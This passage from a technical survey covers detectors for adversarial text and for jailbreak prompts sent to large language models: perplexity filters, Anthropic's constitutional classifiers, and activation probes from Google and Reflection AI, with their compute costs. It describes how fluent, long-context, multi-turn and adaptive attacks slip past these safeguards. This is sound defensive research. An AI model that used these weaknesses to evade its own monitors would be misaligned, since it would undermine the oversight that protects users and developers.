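ELECTRA has an advantage over gradients because it picks words that are out of place rather than words that are important to the classifier. In a normal review, the most important words express the opinion, and masking several of them can change the classifier's verdict and cause a false alarm. The oddest words in a normal review are more often names, and masking those is less likely to change the verdict.

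Zhu and colleagues tested the method on part of Yoo and colleagues' collection of attacks. It was the best of seven detectors in 11 of 12 combinations, with AUROCs between 96.5% and 98.9%, but they left out SST-2, on which the earlier detectors had done worst. A typical SST-2 sentence has 16 words, so masking five tokens would remove up to a third of it and could easily change the verdict on a normal sentence.

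They also timed the detectors on 2,444 news items with a typical length of 44 words, using one RTX 3090 graphics processor. Divided by the number of texts, their results are:

| Detector | Runs of the classifier | Time per text |
|---|---|---|
| None (classifier only) | 1 | 3.6 ms |
| RTD-Guard | 2 | 14 ms |
| Robust density estimation | 1 | 26 ms |
| Frequency method | 2 | 32 ms |
| Perplexity with GPT-2 | 0 | 50 ms |
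| Removing words one at a time | 1 per word, plus 1 | 157 ms |

RTD-Guard takes four times as long as the classifier alone, though Zhu and colleagues describe its time as only marginally higher. Removing words one at a time takes 43 times as long as the classifier alone, which fits the typical length of the texts. At the same speed per run, this method would take about 0.7 seconds on a 200-word text, and probably more because each run takes longer on longer texts.

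### A benchmark with nine attacks

Most of these results come from tests on a few attacks. *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (Colombo, Picot and colleagues, 2023) introduces STAKEOUT, a benchmark that covers nine attacks on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, including some that change letters instead of whole words. The texts come from IMDB, SST-2 and AG News.

The same paper introduces a detector called LAROUSSE, which doesn't assume that embeddings follow a normal distribution. It cuts the embedding space in two at random, many thousands of times. For each cut, it records what share of the training texts with the same label lie on the same side as the new text. A text near the middle of those training texts has many of them on its side of every cut, while a text near the edge sometimes has very few, so a low average share suggests an attack.

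LAROUSSE had the best average AUROC on the benchmark, 92.0% for BERT and 93.4% for RoBERTa. But when it caught 90% of the attacks, it also flagged 32% and 29% of normal texts, respectively. At the same detection rate, Mahalanobis distance computed from the logits flagged 32% for both models, although its AUROC was 2 to 3 percentage points lower.

The results also varied widely around the averages. On SST-2, the false alarm rate was below 10% for one attack and above 70% for another. On IMDB, it varied by more than 30 percentage points for two of the attacks, depending on which normal reviews Colombo and colleagues happened to draw for the test. A ranking of detectors based on one attack and one sample of texts is therefore not very reliable.

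Perplexity averaged 76% to 78%, much worse than LAROUSSE, but came close to it on some attacks, including one that misspells words. Colombo and colleagues suggest combining several kinds of score, since different kinds seem to catch different attacks.

### Foreign and altered texts look odd at different layers

Whether one detector could find both altered and out-of-distribution texts depends on where in the network each kind looks unusual. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification*, tested this with 12-layer BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. They fitted Gaussian distributions to the training texts' embeddings at every layer, then measured how well each layer separated normal texts from out-of-distribution ones and from altered ones.

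Foreign texts already stood out at the first layer. Detection worked best at the second, with an AUROC of about 85% or more for every pair of datasets. In later layers, some foreign texts became more like normal ones. When the classifier was trained on IMDB reviews, this happened with SST-2 sentences and Yelp reviews, which also express opinions.

Altered texts showed the opposite pattern. They were almost impossible to tell from normal texts in the early layers and became detectable only from about the tenth layer. Detection usually worked best at the last layer. This makes sense because the attacks replaced fewer than a quarter of the words with synonyms, so the vocabulary stayed much the same. The change becomes detectable only where the network combines the words to classify the text.

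A distance measured at an early layer would therefore miss most altered texts, and one measured at the last layer could miss some foreign texts. The classifier's confidence wouldn't reliably detect both kinds either, because it was consistently lower for altered texts than for normal ones but only sometimes lower for foreign texts.

Chiang and Lee therefore use two scores in sequence. A distance score at the second layer first removes foreign texts, with AUROCs between 86% and 100%. Maximum softmax probability then separates altered texts from normal ones, with AUROCs between 75% and 98%. They tested the second step as if the first had worked perfectly, so the second range is somewhat optimistic. Using two detectors also increases false alarms. If each flags 5% of normal texts, together they could flag up to 10%.

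They say softmax confidence is as powerful as robust density estimation, but their results only partly support this. The two methods performed about equally against the TextFooler attack on IMDB. Against the BAE attack on news items, softmax confidence reached 89%, while Yoo and colleagues reported 95% to 97% for robust density estimation.

The foreign texts in this study also came from different collections, which often differed in length and vocabulary. An unseen topic from the same source might not stand out in such early layers. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning made unseen topics easier to detect, which suggests that later layers may be more useful for detecting them.

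### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

All these tests measure how well detectors do against particular attacks. A stronger standard would be that no attack of a given size succeeds. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that, if computing time doesn't matter, meeting this standard is about as hard as building a classifier that such attacks can't fool.

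The theorem treats the detector and the classifier it protects as one system $D$, which gives each text either a label or a rejection. Let $d(x, x')$ be the distance between two texts. The system is robust on a text $x$ with true label $y$, up to distance $e$, if it meets two conditions:

- It gives the unaltered text $x$ the label $y$.
- It gives every text within distance $e$ of $x$ either the label $y$ or a rejection.

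A robust *classifier* has to do more, because it can't reject anything and must give every text within the stated distance the correct label. The theorem shows how to build a classifier $C$ that is robust up to distance $e/2$ on every text where $D$ is robust up to $e$. For a possibly altered text $\hat{x}$, it works as follows:

1. Run $D$ on $\hat{x}$. If the result is a label, return it.
2. If $D$ rejects $\hat{x}$, search the texts within distance $e/2$ of $\hat{x}$ until $D$ accepts one, and return that text's label.
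3. If $D$ rejects them all, return a random label.

To see why this works, suppose $D$ is robust on $x$ up to distance $e$ and an attacker changes $x$ into $\hat{x}$, with $d(x, \hat{x}) \le e/2$. If $D$ labels $\hat{x}$, the label must be $y$, since $\hat{x}$ is within distance $e$ of $x$.

If $D$ rejects $\hat{x}$, the search is certain to find an acceptable text, because the original $x$ is itself within $e/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and $D$ accepts it. The search may find a different text $x'$ first. But then the triangle inequality gives

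$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{e}{2} + \frac{e}{2} = e,$$

so $x'$ is also within distance $e$ of $x$, and the label $D$ gives it must again be $y$. In every case $C$ returns the correct label, which completes the proof.

For text, the distance can be the number of words that differ. Suppose the vocabulary consists of groups of 51 interchangeable words, so that every word has 50 synonyms. A detector robust to four substitutions then yields a classifier robust to two. If an attacker has changed two words of a 20-word review and the detector rejects the result, the classifier may have to search every version that differs from it by one or two words:

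$$20 \times 50 + \binom{20}{2} \times 50^2 = 1{,}000 + 475{,}000 = 476{,}000.$$

Checking all of these versions at RTD-Guard's speed of 14 milliseconds per text would take almost two hours. A 200-word review would have nearly 50 million versions, and checking them would take more than eight days.

The reverse also holds. A classifier robust up to $e/2$ can serve as a detector robust up to $e$ by rejecting any text that has a differently labelled text within distance $e/2$. Suppose an attacker changes four words and the new text gets a wrong label. Undoing two of the changes gives a text halfway between the two versions. It is only two words from the original, so a robust classifier labels it correctly. It is also two words from the altered text, so the search finds the disagreement and the detector rejects the altered text. (With an odd number of changes there is no exact midpoint, so for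 text this direction needs an even $e$.)

### What the theorem implies about published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check the results reported for 14 published image detectors. In 12 cases, the results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. For example, one detector's results implied that the system handled 75% of images correctly despite changes of size 2.9. By the theorem, a classifier with 75% accuracy under changes of size 1.45 would then exist, but the best known classifier reached only 30%.

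The slow search doesn't make such a classifier much more plausible, because the construction uses no extra training data, and Tramèr cites evidence that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. So the developers had either unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification or overestimated how robust their detectors were.

The second explanation is more likely, because most of the developers had tested only against fixed attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. In later tests, attackers who adapted to the detector defeated many such defences. One detector's claim covered changes larger than the typical distance between an image of one digit and the nearest image of another, which is enough to turn a 3 into an 8.

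Results from methods with a mathematical guarantee fit the theorem much better. On one image dataset, the best classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39%, and a detector guaranteed against changes twice as large reached 37%.

The same check works for text. Tramèr estimates a system's robust accuracy by subtracting the false alarm rate, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. For RTD-Guard against TextFooler on news items, that gives 100% − 10% − 2.5% − 7.5% = 80%. If the 80% held against every attack of the same size, there would be a classifier that labelled at least 80% of news items correctly under any attack half as large. But Zhu and colleagues tested only four fixed attacks, so their results can't establish robustness to every attack.

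### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem applies only to small alterations of texts that the system labels correctly. It doesn't limit the detection of natural shifts, such as a tax form appearing among film reviews, because those texts differ by far more than a few words. A detector could therefore recognise every tax form and still be easy to fool by replacing words in a review with synonyms.

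It also doesn't limit performance against attackers who don't adapt. If someone runs a ready-made attack program without knowing about the detector, the detector may well catch 95% of the resulting texts. The results in this section are reasonable estimates for that situation, as long as the texts and attacks are similar to those in the tests.

The proof needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, but similarity of meaning often doesn't obey it. "Smart" is close to "sharp", and "sharp" is close to "pointed", but a "pointed comedy" is not a "smart comedy". If a detector is robust only to direct synonyms of the original words, the search in the proof may reach texts outside that range, where the detector could give a wrong label. Counting each step from one synonym to the next as a change would solve this, but the detector would then have to be robust to chains of synonyms as well.

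Even under the theorem, a fast, robust detector could exist without an equally fast robust classifier. The theorem's construction turns a detector that takes milliseconds into a classifier that may take hours, and Tramèr considers it implausible that this construction could be made efficient.

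## Detecting attack prompts sent to large language models

Someone who attacks a large language model wants an answer that the developer has trained the model to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. Researchers call a prompt that gets past this training a jailbreak. The attacker writes the whole prompt, whereas someone who attacks a text classifier has to preserve the meaning of an existing text, which limits how many words they can change.

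Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) point out in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that nobody reads attack prompts before they reach the model, so attackers gain little by making them hard to notice. An attack prompt can be gibberish or fluent English. Harmless prompts vary just as much, since people often send language models code, fragments and typing errors.

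How unusual a text looks is a poor guide to its meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives a small example using GPT-2 perplexity, which is higher for text that is less likely under the model. "This film is good" scores 137, "This film is bad" scores 237, and "This film is goodd" scores 1,045. The typo raises the score far more than the change that reverses the meaning.

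### Perplexity filters

In 2023, researchers published software that adds a short string to a forbidden request and adjusts the string until the model complies. The strings mostly look like gibberish, so they have a high perplexity. A perplexity filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold.

For *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated 1,407 prompts with this software and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000, and every prompt they counted as a real attack scored above 200. They then scored about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Most of those in proper English scored well below the attacks, but some harmless prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks. These were often single words or short phrases, especially ones with code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

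Length helps separate attacks from odd but harmless prompts. The attacks are long because they consist of a complete request plus the added string, while many of the harmless prompts are very short. Alon and Kamfonas trained a set of decision trees on perplexity and length together, which caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks in the test set. Judging by their published scores, it raised at most one or two false alarms among roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts. The test was easy, however, because all the attacks came from the same 67 requests and the same program.

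The same detector caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set. The jailbreaks' perplexity was similar to that of ordinary prompts, so no threshold would have separated the two.

Jain and colleagues used the protected model itself to compute perplexity, which should add little computing because the model has to process the prompt anyway. They also tried checking the prompt in windows of ten tokens, which helps when a long prompt hides a short string of gibberish in ordinary text. If 200 tokens have a perplexity of 30 and another 20 have a perplexity of 10,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only 51, but a window that covers only the gibberish still scores 10,000. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* scores each token, so the detector can point to the suspicious part of a prompt.

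Across five models, at most 1% of the machine-made attacks passed either filter. But the plain filter also flagged an average of 6% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter flagged an average of 9%, reaching 16% with one of the models. Jain and colleagues call this untenable if the system drops the flagged prompts, and suggest sending them to other defences instead.

They also tested attacks adapted to the filter by making the added text look more normal. These attacks were less effective, and the windowed filter still caught most of them. That result depended on the attack software of the time. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025) found that a perplexity filter worked against gibberish attacks but was largely ineffective against a program that writes fluent attacks.

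Jain and colleagues set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, the collection of harmful instructions on which Ganguly and colleagues tested T3, so all of those instructions pass by design. The filter detects gibberish and relies on the model to refuse the request once the gibberish is gone, which leaves it nothing to detect in a fluent attack.

### Classifiers trained on a written policy

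Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead trained detectors to recognise particular kinds of forbidden content, however ordinary the wording (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025).

The process starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted topics. For chemical weapons, permitted topics include explaining high-school chemistry, and restricted ones include acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers for every topic. To add variety, the developers translate and paraphrase these texts, combine them with known kinds of jailbreak, and have a language model generate new attacks. They also include a large amount of harmless text.

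Two classifiers, both language models fine-tuned on this material, protect the main model. The input classifier checks the prompt. After each token of the answer, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Checking the answer makes attacks harder, because even a well-disguised request succeeds only if the answer contains information the attacker can use.

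A sample of prompts from people paid to attack the system succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with ordinary safety training. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

Anthropic had invited 405 people to attack this prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got it to answer ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 4,700 hours of work, nobody submitted a jailbreak that got answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical to use.

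Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the main model, and on 5,000 real conversations it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts that used methods missing from its training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. When they instead prompted a larger Claude model to act as the classifier, it cost more, caused more refusals and blocked fewer attacks.

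People thus spent thousands of hours attacking one system, while the low refusal rate was measured on another. The evidence that the practical version resists attacks comes from automated tests, in which nobody adapted their attacks to it.

### A cheap probe in front of a costlier classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version of Anthropic's classifiers. Further testing had found attacks in which neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful by itself, so Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the prompt. It was harder to fool but used 50% more computation than the earlier pair.

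Most traffic is harmless, so a full check of every exchange wastes most of that computing. The final system uses a probe to decide which exchanges need one. At each token $t$, the main model has already computed its activations, the internal numbers from which it predicts the next token. The probe combines those from all layers, $\psi_t$, into a single probability of harm,

$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot \psi_t + b),$$

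where $w$ and $b$ are learned and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. For a version of Google's Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

Training such a probe raises a difficulty, because the labels apply to whole conversations while the probe has to score every token. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one of them turns to weapons. If every token counts equally, training pushes the score for the shared opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token by

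$$a_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s/\tau}},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, averaged over 16 tokens, and $\tau$ is a constant, set to 1. A harmful passage with a score of 3 then counts about 1,100 times as much per token as an opening with a score of −4, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless without a penalty. The averaging prevents one odd token from setting off an alarm.

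On about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, though the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than either alone. The final system sends any exchange with a high enough probe score to the separate classifier, then blocks or allows it based on a weighted average of the two scores.

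Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that answered more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| System | Computing overhead (earlier pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
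| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the compute the earlier system added, not of the main model's compute. If the earlier system added about 24% to the main model's compute, as it did in 2025, the new one adds less than 1%. The saving comes from the probe, which sent only 5.5% of queries to the second stage in a month of tests on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic.

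Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073% of queries, which makes the improvement smaller. The two systems in the middle rows that have no probe refused fewer queries than the final system.

The table is also weak evidence that the final system is more secure than the one above it. At the rate for the two classifiers in sequence, 198,000 attempts would have turned up an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities, so finding only one could easily be chance. Even at the earliest system's rate, there would have been a 12% chance of finding one or none. No attack on the final system got the model to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. Experts outside the paid programme did eventually find universal jailbreaks for the two classifiers in sequence, using a lot of effort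 and automated tools.

### Short training texts and long prompts

Probes also save computing in training, as long as the training texts are short. But Google DeepMind had trouble when it used probes trained on short texts to check much longer ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers trained the probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on prompts that contained large amounts of computer code. The harmless prompts in that test averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

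The simplest probe averages its score over all tokens, so a harmful request of 100 tokens gets about 0.01% of the weight in a prompt of 900,000. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, much as AP-OOD does, but in a long enough prompt the ordinary tokens can still outweigh the harmful ones. If each harmful token got 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 100 harmful tokens would have over 99% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 25% in a prompt of 900,000.

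Kramár and colleagues tested several remedies. They set the thresholds on other data, with a strong preference for avoiding false alarms on ordinary prompts:

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest single token | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
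| Design found by automated search | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Using the highest token score avoids the dilution, because adding harmless text can't lower a maximum. But any of 900,000 tokens can score high by accident, which explains the 44%. The windowed version averages the scores of ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average, so one stray high score matters less.

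Training on long prompts worked best but cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. The automated search used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions. It tried about 2,500 designs and independently found one close to taking the maximum.

The windowed probe still had trouble with other changes. It missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, compared with 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a classifier. When a language model had rewritten the harmful requests to look like natural parts of a longer text, the probe missed 42% and Gemini 21%. The probe did better than Gemini on a collection of known jailbreaks, missing 2% compared with 9%. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt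 to the detector.

These weaknesses hardly affect the overall error used to rank the detectors, because it weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That weighting is sensible when attacks are rare, but an operator who worries mainly about missed attacks might rank the same detectors differently.

Kramár and colleagues at Google also combined a probe with a language model. Anthropic's system sends every exchange with a high probe score to the second stage, while Google's relies on the probe alone when the score is very high or very low and uses the language model only for scores in between. Google's combination had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, although these estimates are very uncertain. Google has since used the findings in probes that monitor real Gemini traffic.

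### Finding the harmful part of a conversation

A coding assistant may work for hours on harmless tasks before someone asks it to break into a server. To stop that step, an operator needs to know where in the conversation the harm occurs. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for locating it, built at Reflection AI, which develops the language model Beam.

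The researchers divided about 65,000 conversations into chunks, each a distinct request, action or explanation, and had a language model label every chunk by answering a long series of policy questions. The probe has only 350,000 parameters. It keeps a running memory of the conversation, so its score at each token depends on what came before.

They compared it with three large language models that received the policy in a prompt and scored each chunk in a single step. In the November 2026 results, each detector's thresholds were set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set:

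| | Probe | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% | 60.6% | 52.0% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 3.5% |
| Harmful conversations caught | 94.1% | 92.6% | 90.7% | 85.8% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% | 5.3% | 4.8% |

The probe leads Kimi K3 by 20 points on chunks, but by 1.5 points when an operator only wants to know which conversations to review. The lead is larger at a stricter threshold, intended to flag 1% of harmless conversations, where the probe caught 80% of harmful conversations and the best language model caught 73%.

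The comparison also favours the probe because it was trained on over a million chunks labelled by the same procedure as the test chunks, while the language models had only the written policy. Some of the probe's advantage may therefore come from learning patterns specific to that procedure.

The language models did better than the probe at low false alarm rates on single requests, which differ from the long conversations the probe was trained on. With the 5% thresholds, the probe caught 79% of harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 76% and flagged 2.9%. The probe, which scored every token, also flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. The language models scored each session as a whole and flagged at most 0.09%.

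In a test of real-time alerts on 2,828 harmful conversations, the probe alerted late, after the first harmful chunk, in 795 and missed 168 altogether.

Alfano and colleagues also ran the probe on recorded attacks by an automated attacker. If every attack flagged by the end of the answer counts as blocked, the probe cut the attacks' success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacker received no feedback from the probe, and the probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 forbidden tasks.

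The probe performs about 690,000 arithmetic operations per token, while Kimi K3 performs about 208 billion for each token it hasn't already processed. The probe slows the system more than this difference implies, because the system holds back each token until the probe has scored it. With 64 users and the model running on four graphics processors, running the probe on one of those processors reduced the model's output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth processor cut the loss to 0.6%, but output per processor was then about 20% lower than without the probe.

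### Unusual text and defined harm

Perplexity filters and T3 detect unusual text. In principle, they can catch new kinds of attack if the text looks unusual, but they also flag harmless unusual text and miss fluent attacks.

Anthropic's classifiers and the probes from Google and Reflection AI detect only the kinds of harm their developers chose. They can let strange code through and still catch a dangerous request of those kinds in plain English. A tax form sent to a coding assistant would be out-of-distribution, but a cyber-misuse probe wouldn't be expected to flag it. A classifier for chemical weapons also wouldn't be expected to catch a request for help with fraud.

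Widening the definition can increase false alarms. When Sharma and colleagues extended their improved method from chemical weapons to biological, radiological and nuclear ones as well, it wrongly refused about 1.7% of real traffic. For chemical weapons alone, it had raised that rate by 0.38 percentage points.

Like other trained detectors, these depend on the examples used to train them. Alfano and colleagues trained one version of their probe only on conversations that their own attack software generated. On conversations from real use and outside suppliers, it scored 0.70, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. A version trained on a set of about the same size that included such conversations scored 0.84.

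Changing what a trained classifier flags usually means collecting new examples and retraining it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* describes a model that avoids this by taking the operator's policy as input with each text it classifies. An operator can add a new category by editing the policy, but still has to know which harm to describe. Reasoning about the policy presumably also makes each check slower than one by a small trained classifier.

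An operator could use both kinds of detector, for example by sending prompts with high perplexity to a policy classifier instead of refusing them. The classifier would then usually let harmless code through. But it would also have to check prompts with ordinary perplexity, because fluent attacks are among them.

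## What detection costs at scale

A detector that has to catch fluent attacks must check every text, so it needs enough computing power for all the traffic. The operator also has to fit the detector, store its reference data, recalibrate it when the text changes, and pay people to review its alarms.

The running cost depends mainly on how large a neural network the detector uses and how many times it has to read each text:

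| Detector | Model runs per text | What it stores | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, energy | 1 | A classifier | Labelled normal texts |
| Outlier exposure | 1 | A classifier | Labelled normal texts, examples of outliers |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1 | An embedding model, the means and one matrix | Normal texts |
| Nearest neighbours | 1, plus a search | An embedding model and all reference embeddings | Normal texts |
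| Perplexity | 1 | A language model | Normal texts |
| Ratio of two language models | 2 | Both models | Normal texts |
| Ensemble of five classifiers | 5 | Five classifiers | Labelled normal texts |
| Removing words one at a time | 1 per word, plus 1 | A classifier and decision trees | Normal and altered texts |
| Probe | None of its own | A small set of weights | Labelled harmful and harmless texts |

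Computing softmax confidence requires almost no extra compute, but only if a classifier already labels every text. Someone screening a stored collection has no classifier running, so even softmax confidence requires running one on every text.

Some detectors also run the network backwards to compute gradients. ODIN, the image detector mentioned earlier, needs an additional forward pass and a full backward pass, according to *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026). A backward pass takes about twice as much computing as a forward one, so ODIN needs about four times as much computing as the classifier alone.

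### Reading ten trillion tokens

A network performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it reads, one multiplication and one addition. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) uses this rule to estimate the cost of filtering training data. *It's All Training* (2026) gives the peak speed of an H100, a common data-centre graphics processor, as 989 trillion operations per second. Suppose it manages 400 trillion in practice. A model with 110 million parameters, about the size of the smaller BERT, then reads 10 trillion tokens in

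$$\frac{2 \times (1.1 \times 10^{8}) \times 10^{13}}{4 \times 10^{14}} = 5.5 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 1,500 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one processor working for an hour. A model with 7 billion parameters takes 97,000. With 1,000 processors, the small model would finish in an hour and a half and the large one in four days.

Designs that need several runs multiply these figures:

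| Design | Runs | GPU-hours for 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One model, 110 million parameters | 1 | 1,500 |
| Ensemble of five such models | 5 | 7,600 |
| Removing words one at a time, same model, 200-word texts | 201 | 307,000 |
| One model, 7 billion parameters | 1 | 97,000 |
| Ratio of two such models | 2 | 194,000 |
| Removing words one at a time, same model, 200-word texts | 201 | 19.5 million |

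Real systems are often slower than this. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes scanning 15 trillion tokens of web pages with a linear model that rated each page's educational value from its embedding. The embedding model has about 110 million parameters, so the calculation above gives 2,300 GPU-hours. The scan took 6,000 hours on H100s, which implies about 150 trillion operations per second per GPU, or fewer if the model skipped the ends of long pages. *It's All Training* assumes 20% of peak speed for its own jobs, and using that assumption here would roughly double every figure in the table.

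Published estimates can also be too low. *Predictive Data Selection* equates 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations with 25 hours on an H100, but finishing in that time would require about twice the peak speed given above. At 400 trillion operations per second, the job would take 125 hours.

Language models that write out their verdicts need more compute, because they produce the answer one token at a time. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes using a model with 0.5 billion parameters to label a 24-trillion-token collection. Cutting the average answer from 791 tokens to 51 made the model ten times as fast. Reading the labels directly from the network, without any written answer, would have made it another 2.7 times as fast.

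Even so, developers do run such models on very large collections. *propella-1* (2026) reports that a model with 4 billion parameters annotated about 500 million documents in 3.5 hours on 3,936 A100s, an older type of GPU. That is about 13,800 GPU-hours, or ten documents per second per GPU.

### Measured times per text

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *NLP-ADBench*, timed detectors that first embed a text and then score the embedding. In one test, the normal texts were news items about sport, business and technology, and the anomalies were world news. LOF compares how crowded the space around an embedding is with the space around its neighbours, and LUNAR uses a neural network to combine the distances to the neighbours:

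| Embedding and detector | AUROC | Embedding time | Detector time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, LOF | 77.1% | 62 ms | 14 ms |
| BERT, LUNAR | 79.0% | 56 ms | 25 ms |
| OpenAI, LOF | 89.6% | 239 ms | 75 ms |
| OpenAI, LUNAR | 90.7% | 267 ms | 110 ms |

Computing the embeddings takes most of the time. OpenAI's embeddings each have 3,072 numbers, four times as many as BERT's. Using them improves detection a lot, but the whole process takes four to five times as long.

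The researchers also tried compressing OpenAI's embeddings to 768 numbers. With LUNAR, this lowered the AUROC to 89.0% and raised the total time from 377 to 409 milliseconds. They suggest that compression packs the embeddings more densely, which makes the detector's task harder. But comparing shorter embeddings takes less arithmetic, so the software may be causing the slowdown.

Times like these are a poor guide to how long a large scan would take. At 377 milliseconds each, 10 million texts would take 44 days if the detector processed them one after another. The news items averaged about 40 tokens, and BERT's arithmetic for 40 tokens takes about 0.02 milliseconds at 400 trillion operations per second. Almost all of the measured 56 milliseconds must therefore come from other delays, many of which a system can avoid by processing texts in large batches.

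Hofmann and colleagues timed their detector AP-OOD on batches of 32 texts with 512 tokens each, using one A100 GPU. Computing the embeddings took 28.4 milliseconds per batch, or less than 1 millisecond per text. AP-OOD added 6.6 milliseconds per batch, while Mahalanobis distance added 0.5.

Their summarisation model then took almost 35 seconds to write summaries for a batch, so a detector that runs before the writing starts can save computing time by stopping foreign texts early. If each stopped text saves its share of the 35 seconds, AP-OOD saves more time than it uses when it stops more than one text in about 5,300. But Hofmann and colleagues also write that the encoder, which computes the embeddings, takes about 10% of the total time. If so, the writing would take far less than 35 seconds, and AP-OOD would have to stop about one text in 40 to make up for the time it uses.

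Two papers report timings for related tasks. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) describes a detector of AI-written text that uses a language model's probabilities. It took 0.176 seconds per text and 15.8 gigabytes of memory on one RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, so 10 million texts a day would need about 20 such GPUs. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) describes a detector of false answers that uses the internal activations of a language model with 14 billion parameters. It added 0.0126 seconds, or about 2%, to the 0.64 seconds the model needed to answer.

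### Storing and searching reference embeddings

For a nearest-neighbour detector with 10 million reference texts, 1,024 numbers per embedding and 4 bytes per number, the stored embeddings take

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 1{,}024 \times 4 = 41\ \text{gigabytes}.$$

For embeddings of 1,024 numbers, Mahalanobis distance with a single mean requires storing only that mean and a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, which takes about 4 megabytes. Storing the embeddings of 10 million texts would take 12 gigabytes at 300 numbers each and 164 gigabytes at 4,096, the smallest and largest sizes in Xiao and Fan's benchmark.

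The search also takes time. Comparing a new embedding with 10 million references takes about 20 billion operations. An embedding model with 340 million parameters uses 340 billion to read a 500-token text, so the search adds only 6%. For a 20-token text message, the model uses 14 billion, so the search takes more operations than the embedding. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026), a study of image classifiers, also found that nearest-neighbour search adds significant overhead when the main model is small.

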